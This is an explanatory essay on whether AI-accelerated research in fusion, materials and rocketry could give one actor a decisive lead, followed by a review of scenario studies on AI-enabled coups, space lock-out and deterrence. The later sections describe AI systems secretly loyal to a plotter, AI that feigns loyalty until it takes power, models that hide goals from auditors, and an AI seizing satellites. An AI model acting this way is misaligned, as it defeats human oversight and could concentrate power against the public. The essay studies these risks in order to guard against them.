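The most studied fusion machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Engineers normally control the plasma's position, current and shape with several linked programs, which they must rework for each new shape. In 2022 a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these programs with one small neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. They trained the network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and learns which actions score well.

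Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they did it:

1. People chose the plasma they wanted and wrote a formula that scored how close the network came to it.
2. The network practised on 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel, usually for one to three days.
3. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma. The network then took over, reading the magnetic sensors and setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

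In the main test, the plasma's edge was on average within about 0.75 cm of its target, compared with the team's goal of 2 cm. The network needed no further training on the real machine. In another test, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably have done this too, but with far more engineering work. The experiments did not test whether using the network would help a reactor produce more energy.

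Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, has since used reinforcement learning to control some of the coils on DIII-D, an American tokamak nearly twice the size of TCV, according to NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar studies on one South Korean and three Chinese tokamaks, some done only in simulation. On MAST Upgrade, a British machine, researchers have tested neural networks that help control the plasma's shape (*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, 2026).

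### Avoiding instabilities at DIII-D

A tearing instability occurs when magnetic field lines in the plasma break and reconnect. Heat escapes, and the plasma may collapse in a disruption that can damage a large reactor. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one network on past DIII-D experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. A second network learned to control the plasma by practising on those predictions. Its score R was

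R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing and k is a limit chosen by the researchers. Suppose k is 0.5. A pressure of 2.3 with a tearing likelihood of 0.6 scores −0.1, while a pressure of 2.0 with a likelihood of 0.45 scores 2.0. The network therefore learns to give up a little pressure to stay below the limit.

The AI controlled the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's existing software worked out the settings for individual beams and coils, and people fixed the other conditions.

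Seo and colleagues describe four plasmas run this way. Two lasted until their planned end and two disrupted. In one failure, the controller had already cut the beams to the minimum that operators allowed, so it could do no more when an instability approached. The other followed a loss of plasma current that the controller had not caused. The results are encouraging because all but one of the session's earlier plasmas had disrupted, but four plasmas are a very small sample. Some of the supporting evidence also depends on the prediction network that the controller trained on. For example, the controller lowered the likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of unstable cases, but that likelihood was the prediction network's own estimate. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

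Better control could still be valuable, because the conditions that produce the most fusion energy also make tearing more likely. At a given pressure, one standard measure of fusion performance rises with 1/q², where q describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring. Lowering q from 4 to 3 multiplies that measure by (4/3)², or about 1.8.

An outsider would find the tearing controller harder to copy than the one at TCV, because the tearing controller learned from real experiments. A company with the best reactor could keep its data secret, and a rival would then have to build its own machine to collect similar data.

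### Fusion results in 2026

The most advanced of the new plasma-control results comes from Princeton's PACMAN, which researchers tested in five experiments on a working tokamak. The software combines several learned models, and people still choose its goals. One of its developers explains in SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* that it reads the sensors and responds in about 20 milliseconds, whereas a person needs seconds. In one experiment, PACMAN predicted a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds before it would have occurred, which left time for around ten adjustments. It could also control six heating systems at once, according to CHIP's *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (2026).

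Of the leading AI companies, Google DeepMind has come closest to a possible lead in fusion, through its work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The two companies announced a formal agreement in October 2025, after four years of joint work. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three projects for SPARC, Commonwealth's demonstration tokamak. One simulates the plasma, another searches for the settings that would produce the most energy, and a third trains neural networks to control the machine, for instance by moving the hot exhaust along the wall so that no part overheats.

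A manager at Commonwealth says the simulator, TORAX, has saved "countless hours", a claim that is hard to check. DeepMind has released TORAX as open-source software, so competitors can use it, but data from SPARC would be easier to keep private. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, reports plans for a digital copy of SPARC that would learn from every run.

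All of this depends on SPARC, whose performance is still unproven. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that SPARC would be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. In August 2026, Commonwealth was still explaining why it expected SPARC to succeed (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). SPARC's goal is Q greater than 1, where Q is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma.

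A power station needs a higher Q. Suppose it turns 40% of its heat into electricity and its heating systems waste half the electricity they use. For each unit of heating power, it produces 0.4(Q + 1) units of electricity and uses 2. It breaks even when

0.4(Q + 1) = 2, so Q = 4

and it needs still more to run its pumps and magnets and have electricity left to sell.

### Predicted crystals

In November 2023, DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found 2.2 million new crystal structures using GNoME, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. They judged about 380,000 of these the most stable. The team called a crystal stable if no mixture of other known materials with the same overall composition would have lower energy. Conventional physics software checked GNoME's promising candidates, and the results became training data for the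 next round.

Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which suggests that GNoME can identify real materials. But these are only about 0.2% of the 380,000, and the calculations did not show how to make the others or what they could be used for.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of the 380,000 structures published by DeepMind and in 2024 reported little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for ordinary use. Because the structures were public, DeepMind's competitors could also use them.

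### The A-Lab and its critics

A second paper in the same issue of *Nature* described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its researchers gave it 58 target materials and reported that it had made 41 of them in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based partly on what it had learned from published papers. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays, and a program identified what they had made. When a recipe failed, the software suggested another. People had built the equipment and supplied the ingredients.

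Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software often misread the X-ray measurements and that it had overlooked disorder. For example, a predicted crystal might contain two metals in strictly alternating positions, while the real product has them mixed at random. The X-ray patterns can look almost the same, so a program may report a new ordered material when the furnace has produced a disordered one that chemists already know. The critics thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

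Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said he had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made and measured samples with little help, but their speed was of limited use because nobody could trust the program that identified the products.

A similar dispute followed the announcement of MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs materials with requested properties. In January 2025, its developers reported that chemists in Shenzhen had made one of its designs. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound already known in the 1970s.

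### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to measure AI's effect on industrial research. He wrote that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, their company created 17% more product prototypes, and the best scientists nearly doubled their output.

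Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work but later raised concerns about it with the university. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The university did not publish details of its investigation, citing student privacy laws.

The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials research. Its design would have been good, though. If a company really introduced an AI tool at random and shared its data with outsiders, they could measure whether the tool sped up research, which can't be done by counting predicted crystals.

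### Autonomous laboratories since 2025

More recent systems have focused on how well a material performs, which is easier to check than whether it is new. In September 2025 MIT researchers described CRESt, which combines AI models with robots that make and test fuel-cell catalysts. Over three months it explored more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Researchers set the goal, talked to CRESt in ordinary language and still did most of the troubleshooting. Other fuel-cell laboratories can test the published recipe without CRESt.

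Another result from 2025 shows that researchers can sometimes speed up a slow experiment by redesigning it. At North Carolina State University, Milad Abolhasani's group made tiny semiconductor crystals in a stream of liquid. The group changed the mixture continuously and measured it every half second instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. This produced at least ten times as much data as earlier methods in the same time.

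An even larger experiment took place in biology. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost of production by 40%. People still handled the supplies and oversaw the equipment.

These laboratories work fast because each sample is small and cheap. A robot can fill hundreds of tiny wells with different liquids in a day, but it can't do the same with rocket engines or reactor walls.

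### Rocket engines designed by software

The best-known engines designed by software come from LEAP 71, a company in Dubai. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* explains that the company's program, Noyron, works from physics and manufacturing rules. It is therefore closer to a conventional design program than to the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from data, though LEAP 71 calls it a "Large Computational Engineering Model". Given the required thrust and propellants, Noyron can produce an engine's complete shape in minutes.

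| Thrust | Progress |
|---|---|
| 5 kilonewtons | Fired in June 2024 |
| 20 kilonewtons (two engines) | Fired less than three weeks after the company set the specifications |
| 200 kilonewtons | Printed by March 2026, with a first firing planned for later that year |
| 2,000 kilonewtons | First firing planned by 2029 |

AEL, which owns the test site, also reported the first firing in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). The 20-kilonewton project, reported in 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, was impressively fast, since engine development usually takes years. But each of the nine first-stage engines on SpaceX's Falcon 9 produces about 845 kilonewtons, and a flight engine also has to work reliably and repeatedly.

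For large engines, design no longer seems to be the slowest step. Noyron can generate a new design in minutes, but in TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*, LEAP 71 gave 2029 as its target for firing the largest engine. A Shanghai company printed the 200-kilonewton engine in 289 hours (12 days), but the engine had not been fired when Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use it in a spacecraft, announced it in March.

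The Exploration Company, a European space firm, has licensed the program for five years, so it is not a secret advantage for one rocket maker. The company will check and test every design itself (3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*).

Rocketry researchers have used learned models for narrower tasks. In 2020, for instance, a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used reinforcement learning to control the start-up of a rocket engine, but only in simulation.

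### What slows the work down

Test sites are scarce, and each one suits only certain engines. DLR had to modify a stand before it could test Prometheus, a European engine that burns liquid methane. Between firings, the propellant lines have to be drained and cleaned before the correct pressure and temperature can be restored, according to Military Aerospace's *DLR tests Prometheus rocket engine with repeated ignitions on upgraded P5 stand*. Automation can speed up these steps but not eliminate them.

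The gap between test campaigns can be much longer. Greta, a European engine with the same thrust as LEAP 71's first, completed its first firings in November 2025. Its next version will not reach the test stand until the end of 2027, according to ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign*. In those two years, engineers have to study the results, revise the design and obtain parts from suppliers in three other countries. AI could shorten the first two tasks considerably.

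Fusion reactions release neutrons that gradually damage the reactor's walls, and Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, calls materials the most intractable obstacle. Suppose a wall has to survive 50 units of damage and the strongest test source can deliver 10 units a year. A full test would then take five years, however quickly AI designed the alloy. Researchers could test many alloys at once, but each new generation would take another five years.

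Tritium fuel is also scarce. A reactor producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kg of tritium a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Designers intend reactors to make their own tritium, but nobody has yet shown at full scale that they can.

Some knowledge is missing from the records that an AI system could study. When the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, the new batches did not work properly. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity, which the modern process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. An AI system could search for such a cause, but it would probably need new samples to find it.

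Governments also have to approve tests, plants and exports. American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors, which should make licensing faster. American law restricts exports of rocket engines and their designs because they have military uses. A government that wanted a lead badly enough could waive many of its own rules, but the wall test would still take five years.

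### Would abundant AI research overcome these limits?

MacAskill expects a century of progress in under ten years, even though experiments are slow. He argues that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on planning the rest. AI systems could also become expert in many fields at once, and robots could eventually run more experiments.

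He also argues that average progress could be fast even if a few fields stayed slow. That point matters less for control of energy, propulsion and materials, because rapid progress in mathematics would not make up for slow progress in reactors.

One of MacAskill's models makes the disagreement precise. Let C be the amount of thinking that goes into research, and P the physical labour and equipment. The speed of research is proportional to

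(C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75

The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The full model also makes new ideas harder to find over time, but this version omits that effect. If P stays fixed, speed is proportional to C^0.525, so making research ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking.

In this model, more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. Now suppose instead that 30% of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, and that thinking C times as fast shortens only the rest. The project then runs 1/(0.3 + 0.7/C) times as fast as before. The two assumptions soon give very different answers:

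| Increase in thinking | Speed if thinking can replace equipment | Speed if experiments take a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 80 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 38 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 million times | 1,400 times | 3.3 times |

The second assumption is too pessimistic if AI can choose experiments well. If the project needed only a fifth as many experiments, they would take 6% of the original project time, and the maximum speedup would rise from 3.3 times to about 17 times. MacAskill accepts that his conclusion becomes less clear if each increase in thinking helps less than the last. In one such model, ten million times as much research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before new ideas become harder to find.

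The experiments so far support different sides in different fields. Plasma control fits MacAskill's argument well, because a network trained only in simulation worked on a real machine. The A-Lab dispute illustrates a risk of relying on simulation, because the calculations used to choose its targets ignored disorder. Reactor wall damage fits the second assumption better, at least until someone builds stronger test sources or finds a reliable way to simulate years of damage.

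Several measurements would help to settle the disagreement:

| What to measure | Result if thinking can replace experiments | Result if experiments set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed for each success, when AI and human experts have the same equipment | AI needs far fewer | Both need about the same number |
| Accuracy of predictions published before SPARC's first runs | High from the start | Poor until many runs have corrected them |
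| Time from specification to an engine approved for flight | Falls almost as much as design time | Barely changes |
| Share of claimed new materials that outside laboratories confirm | High, even for unfamiliar kinds of material | High only for close relatives of known materials |

In plasma control, at least, any lead from faster research has been short. DeepMind's results at the TCV tokamak were published in 2022, and Chinese researchers published a similar controller for their HL-3 tokamak two years later.

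## Scenario studies of how a technological lead would be used and resisted

An actor with a lasting technological lead would still have to use it to gain power over people while others resisted. No experiment can test how such a contest would go, so researchers write scenarios. A good scenario shows that a route to power is consistent, meaning that each step is possible given the ones before it. It also exposes the route's weak points, since the writer has to decide who obeys each order, who pays for each machine and what everyone else does meanwhile.

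A scenario cannot show how likely the route is. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because every detail is another thing that has to happen. A scenario in which the attempt fails is also limited evidence of safety, since somebody determined to gain power might find a route the writer overlooked.

### Seizing power within one country

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and they identify three risk factors:

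- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to a single leader.
- AI systems might be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone.
- A few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could also gain exclusive access to the technology it develops. Once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project can improve its systems much faster than its rivals. Its chief executive, or a government official, could then keep the best system private for security or productivity reasons. That person could use it to develop new weapons without human engineers who could warn the public.

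Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 one AI project could run one to ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Since each copy could work about five times as many hours as a human worker, this would equal 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with fewer than four billion in the world. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, which may not be true by then.

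The weakest part of this route is turning a design into a working machine. Billions of AI researchers could design a new engine or weapon without anyone outside noticing, but test stands, fuel deliveries and factories are much harder to hide. Plotters might avoid this problem by hacking robots that the army already has, which would require no new physical technology.

Coup plotters with loyal AI would also no longer need human supporters, who can refuse to help, as the shah's commanders did in Iran. They would not need to control the whole army either, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

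A democracy might create such an army by accident. In one example from Forethought's study, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry during an international crisis. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The head of state may not be planning a coup at the time, but the robots would later obey some of their illegal orders.

Training military AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but somebody has to decide which orders are illegal. Davidson gives an example in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), a research newsletter. A general orders an automated army corps to occupy the US Capitol and shows it a legal opinion approving the order. The opinion is from the proper government office, but the office's new head is an associate of the general. The AI judges the legal reasoning unsound. It may carry out a coup if it obeys, but refusing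 would put its own judgement above that of an official legal body, and a habit of overruling officials would be dangerous in an AI whose own aims were wrong.

The plotters could also be wrong about whether their AI is loyal to them. Davidson and his co-authors think a coup might succeed for a while with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, until those systems took power for themselves and turned a concentration of power into a loss of human control.

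A coup in one country would bring power over the rest of the world only if that country was far ahead of all others. Davidson and his co-authors think very rapid AI progress might create such a lead. The United States could plausibly have one in space launch, among other technologies.

### A near-monopoly on launches

In a podcast episode, Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the two researchers discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Starship would have to fly very often. If everyone else launched the same 537 tonnes as in 2025, SpaceX would have to launch 99 times as much:

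99 × 537 tonnes ≈ 53,000 tonnes a year

At 100 tonnes a flight, this would take about 530 flights a year, or ten a week. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, another episode with Parrack, put the chance of daily Starship launches by 2032 below 5%. A 90% share would be much easier to reach because it would take about 4,800 tonnes a year, roughly twice what SpaceX launched in 2025.

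Even a 99% share would not keep other countries out of space, because they could still launch as much as they do now. To keep them out, the leader would have to take the places they wanted or stop their rockets. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, call the first soft lock-out and the second hard lock-out.

In a soft lock-out, the leader fills the most useful orbits with data centres or claims the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival space industry that would otherwise cost about $1 trillion, an increase of only 5% to 7%. If the rival's industry were doubling every year, a 7% increase would delay it by about five weeks.

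In a hard lock-out, weapons in orbit destroy rivals' rockets as they climb. The weapons would be much like those the Trump administration wants for Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system. Interceptors on land, at sea or in the air cannot reach a long-range missile in time from safe locations, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of an American Physical Society talk.

FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to Brilliant Pebbles, an American proposal from about 35 years ago. Each interceptor would have waited in orbit inside a small satellite that could find the target with its own sensors, without help from other satellites. Launching enough of them was extremely difficult at the time. Starship could make it much easier, so a lead in launch capacity might become a lead in weapons.

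Stone and colleagues estimate that interceptors covering today's fixed launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $600 billion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year total averages $30–80 billion a year, or 3–8% of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends annually on its military, so cost would not prevent the country from trying to build them.

### How rivals could break a lock-out

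Rivals could launch many rockets at once, destroy the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons or threaten war on Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's launch sites. A country could also launch from ships, as China already does, and avoid the fixed sites that the cost estimate depends on.

A long war in space would favour whoever could replace lost satellites. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary announced that the United States had weapons in orbit, without saying what kind or how many. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that future advantage in space will depend on an industry that can keep launching throughout a war, and that American strategy has focused too much on surprise attacks. A country with most of the world's launch capacity would seem to have this advantage,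 but the paper also points out that a few companies dominate the American space industry. If SpaceX provided nearly all of the country's launches, an enemy could remove much of the advantage by damaging a few launch pads.

A successful lock-out would also have to last. Stone and colleagues note that the space industry makes up about 0.6% of the world economy today. If the leader's space industry doubled every year while the economy on Earth stood still, it would need 7.4 years to become as large:

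0.6% × 2^7.4 ≈ 100%

If each doubling took two years, it would need almost 15 years. If rivals had a 20% chance of breaking the lock-out each year, the lock-out would have a 21% chance of lasting seven years (0.8⁷) and a 4% chance of lasting 15 (0.8¹⁵).

The economy on Earth would probably be growing too. If it also doubled every year, the space industry would never catch up. Stone and his co-authors expect faster growth in space because solar panels collect more energy in orbit and waste heat will eventually limit industry on Earth. But even with annual doubling, waste heat would take nearly seven years to warm Earth's surface by 1.2 K, so a leader could not rely on it to hold rivals back early on.

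Stone and his co-authors give the following odds for how an early lead in space would turn out:

| Outcome | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Space reflects the balance of power that already exists on Earth | About 10% |
| The leader gains a large advantage that a well-funded rival could still overcome | About 85% |
| Hard lock-out gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage | About 5% |

These are judgements, and the arguments behind them apply to a world in which AI has already set off a rapid expansion into space. Anyone who doubts that this expansion will happen would have reason to put the overall chance of a decisive advantage below 5%.

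Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it, much as it declined to use its nuclear monopoly to rule other countries. A leader who had taken over the American government in a coup would have fewer reasons to hold back, because no voters or generals could object.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Satellite launch rockets and long-range missiles both spend their first minutes climbing under power and giving off bright exhaust, so a system that could destroy one might also destroy the other. A rival would therefore see a lock-out as a threat to its nuclear deterrent as well as to its space industry.

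Present technology gives little support to that fear. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, yet none of its systems has been shown to stop even one missile or warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. The article concludes that there is no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future.

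Defence against a large arsenal has to be almost perfect. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If it fired them all, a shield that stopped 90% would let 60 through, and one that stopped 99% would let six through. To reduce the expected number below one, the shield would have to stop more than 99.8%.

A leader that struck first could manage with a weaker shield. If it destroyed 90% of the warheads before launch and the shield stopped 90% of the rest, six out of 600 would get through. Much better surveillance, which AI might provide, could therefore weaken deterrence even if the shield was far from perfect. AI would also help the other side hide its missiles and build better decoys. Nuclear weapons on aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles would avoid interceptors designed to hit rising rockets.

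The danger might be greatest while the system was still incomplete. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent in three years would have a reason to attack the satellites now, even if it was wrong about how well they would work.

### Power from satellites alone

An AI system might try to gain power by taking control of satellites already in orbit. There were about 15,800 active satellites in May 2026. In this scenario, a superintelligent AI controls several hundred or several thousand commercial satellites but cannot take over well-protected military ones. It has no robots, factories or human agents on the ground.

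| Level of power | Meaning | What the AI could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Temporary chaos or loss of services | Widespread disruption |
| Coercion | Lasting pressure to make people take particular actions | Some, until governments restored services |
| Control | Durable power to set policy and enforce it | Temporary control in a few areas at most |

Satellites are less essential than they may appear. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, while the Covid-19 pandemic cost it about $9.6 billion a day. Less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite. Large financial firms keep atomic clocks that can replace GPS timing, and the best of these clocks can do so for months. American airports have a backup network of radio beacons. Ships, remote regions and some Pacific islands have fewer alternatives and would suffer more.

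The governments' position would improve over time. They could switch to cables and other backups, regain or shut down ground stations and, if necessary, destroy satellites, while the AI could not replace the satellites it lost. The AI would probably do better by staying hidden and using satellites to watch people, but governments could move sensitive work out of sight once they suspected they were being watched.

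This result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI system controls nothing on the ground. An AI system that ran rocket factories and launch pads could replace its losses, and the governments might then run out of anti-satellite weapons first. Satellites would also be much more useful to an AI system that had an army to guide. Human control of launch sites is therefore a safeguard against an AI system waging a long war in space.

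### Sabotage and racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act before a lead becomes overwhelming. They describe a form of deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI can expect others to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. Governments that expect this have little to gain by trying.

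Projects in energy, propulsion and materials would be easier to sabotage than AI software, because engineers can copy a program to another building, but a launch pad or reactor factory takes months or years to rebuild. The threat of sabotage may still fail if a project advances faster than spies can follow it, or if its owner can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat could also start a war by mistake, because nobody has agreed how large a lead would justify an attack.

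A simple condition shows when sabotage would make sense. Let p be the chance that the leader will gain the ability to dominate a rival, u the chance that it would use it, L the rival's loss if it did, and C the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. The rival gains by attacking if

p × u × L > C

In an invented example with p at 50%, u at 60%, L at 100 and C at 20, the left side is 30, which exceeds C, so the rival attacks. If the leader could convince its rival that u was only 30%, the left side would fall to 15 and the rival would hold back.

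*Demonstrating Restraint* is about how the United States could lower u by persuading other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is easy to doubt, because nobody could enforce it once the United States was able to dominate everyone. The United States would have to give something up in advance, for example by letting foreign inspectors count its interceptors or by keeping too few of them to stop a rival's launches. But inspections may show a saboteur where to strike. The Baruch Plan failed partly because each side wanted the other to accept a period of weakness first.

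Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government racing to build superintelligent AI to make itself safer would end up in more danger. People who want to race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a race gives the losing side a strong reason to attack. It also gives developers less time to make their AI controllable and leaves enormous power in the hands of a few people in the winning country.

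They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. These invented numbers show what each choice is worth to one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it does better to hold back as well when

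10q > 8q + 4(1 − q), so q > 2/3

Inspections that raised q from a half to three-quarters would therefore change its decision. But if winning the race were worth 12 instead of 8, the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and inspections alone would not stop it. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of racing is about the value of winning, which depends on whether the winner could control its AI and survive its rivals' attempts to stop it.

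In Forethought's newsletter, Parrack gives a different reason not to race. He argues that the United States can slow its frontier AI research without giving up its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. He considers this advantage more durable than a research lead of a few months. Slower research would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It would do less to reassure China, which would still face a country able to run nine times as many AI workers.

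### Several suppliers

The coup study recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Whether more suppliers help depends on how much of the force a plotter needs. Suppose that each supplier has a 10% chance of having built secret loyalties into its systems, independently of the others, and that any compromised systems would act together. The chance that enough of the force is compromised is then:

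| Share of the force a plotter needs | One supplier | Three equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 10% | 27% |
| Two-thirds | 10% | 2.8% |
| All of it | 10% | 0.1% |

If a third of the force is enough to carry out a coup, having three suppliers makes a coup more likely, because a plotter has three chances to succeed. The rule works only if the other two-thirds can notice a coup and fight it. The suppliers also have to be independent, because three companies that trained their systems on the same model's output might all have the same hidden fault.

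Several suppliers would be useful in launch and energy too, but the alternatives have to work, unlike Blue Origin's grounded New Glenn rocket.

### Audits and rules of command

Independent auditors could examine an AI system for secret loyalties before an army or power company used it. This would be difficult because a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it, as researchers have shown with experimental models. It would be even harder if the audited company had much better AI than the auditors.

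Repeated audits help most when they use different methods. If three teams each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they all use the same test and always get the same result, the chance stays at 50%. Auditors would also have to return after every update, since a company could retrain the system after they leave. Physical technology is easier to audit because inspectors can count rockets and measure a power plant's output.

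Stefan Torges, also writing in Forethought's newsletter, warns that automation could let a single hack, disloyal insider or misaligned system turn most of a country's forces against it. He recommends that armies borrow safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons, such as authenticating every order with cryptography so that forces act only on genuine ones.

Authentication would stop a thief or a hacker, but not a lawful commander who planned a coup. American nuclear procedures have the same limitation. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can order them to. An automated army would also need a rule requiring several independent people to approve any large domestic operation.

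A sufficiently determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Davidson et al. accept this, but point out that one person could not remove some of them, such as limits the supplier built into the AI. Others would at least make the attempt visible, and a leader with no clear opportunity might never try.

### The danger of sharing

The coup study also recommends that AI companies share their most powerful systems with several independent groups, so that courts, legislators and auditors would have AI as good as the executive's. One objection is that wider access also spreads dangerous technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep advanced chips and the files that make up the most capable models away from terrorists and criminals.

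The risk that someone loses control of a system grows with the number of holders. If each holder has a 1% chance a year of losing control, the chance of at least one loss within ten years is about 10% with one holder and 39% with five. With 100 holders, a loss is practically certain. Going from one holder to five is therefore worthwhile only if it removes a danger of monopoly that is larger than the added risk.

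People can share the benefits of a technology without handing over the technology, and how much they need to share differs from case to case:

| Technology | What a single holder could do | What full sharing could spread | A more limited alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Plan a coup that nobody else could detect | Skills in hacking and weapons design | Monitored access for courts, legislators and auditors |
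| Cheap fusion power | Threaten countries that had closed their other plants | A source of neutrons for making bomb material | Widely licensed designs, with inspections |
| Cheap launches | Decide who may reach orbit | Missile technology | A legal duty to serve all lawful customers |
| Molecular factories | Build an arsenal in secret | Machines that could make weapons and copies of themselves | Factories under joint control |

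The objection is strongest for molecular factories, since one unrestricted copy could make more. It is much weaker for fusion power. A country that licensed its reactor design to 20 others would give up most of its leverage, and inspectors could watch for misuse at the plants, which are large and hard to hide. Monitored access to AI falls between the two. It keeps the model's files in one place, but the company running the service can still switch it off, so courts and legislators would need a guarantee that the company could not do this during a dispute.

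### Rules for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids part of what a leader in space might attempt. It bars territorial claims, bans weapons of mass destruction in space and requires that everyone be free to explore (Prospect, *The new race for space*, 2026). In October 2025 the treaty had 118 parties, including all the major space powers.

A hard lock-out would violate the freedom to explore, but the interceptors would be legal because they are not weapons of mass destruction. Soft lock-out is harder to challenge, because a company that fills an orbit with data centres has not claimed sovereignty over it, even if nobody else can safely use it. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they mine in space, which some governments think conflicts with the treaty.

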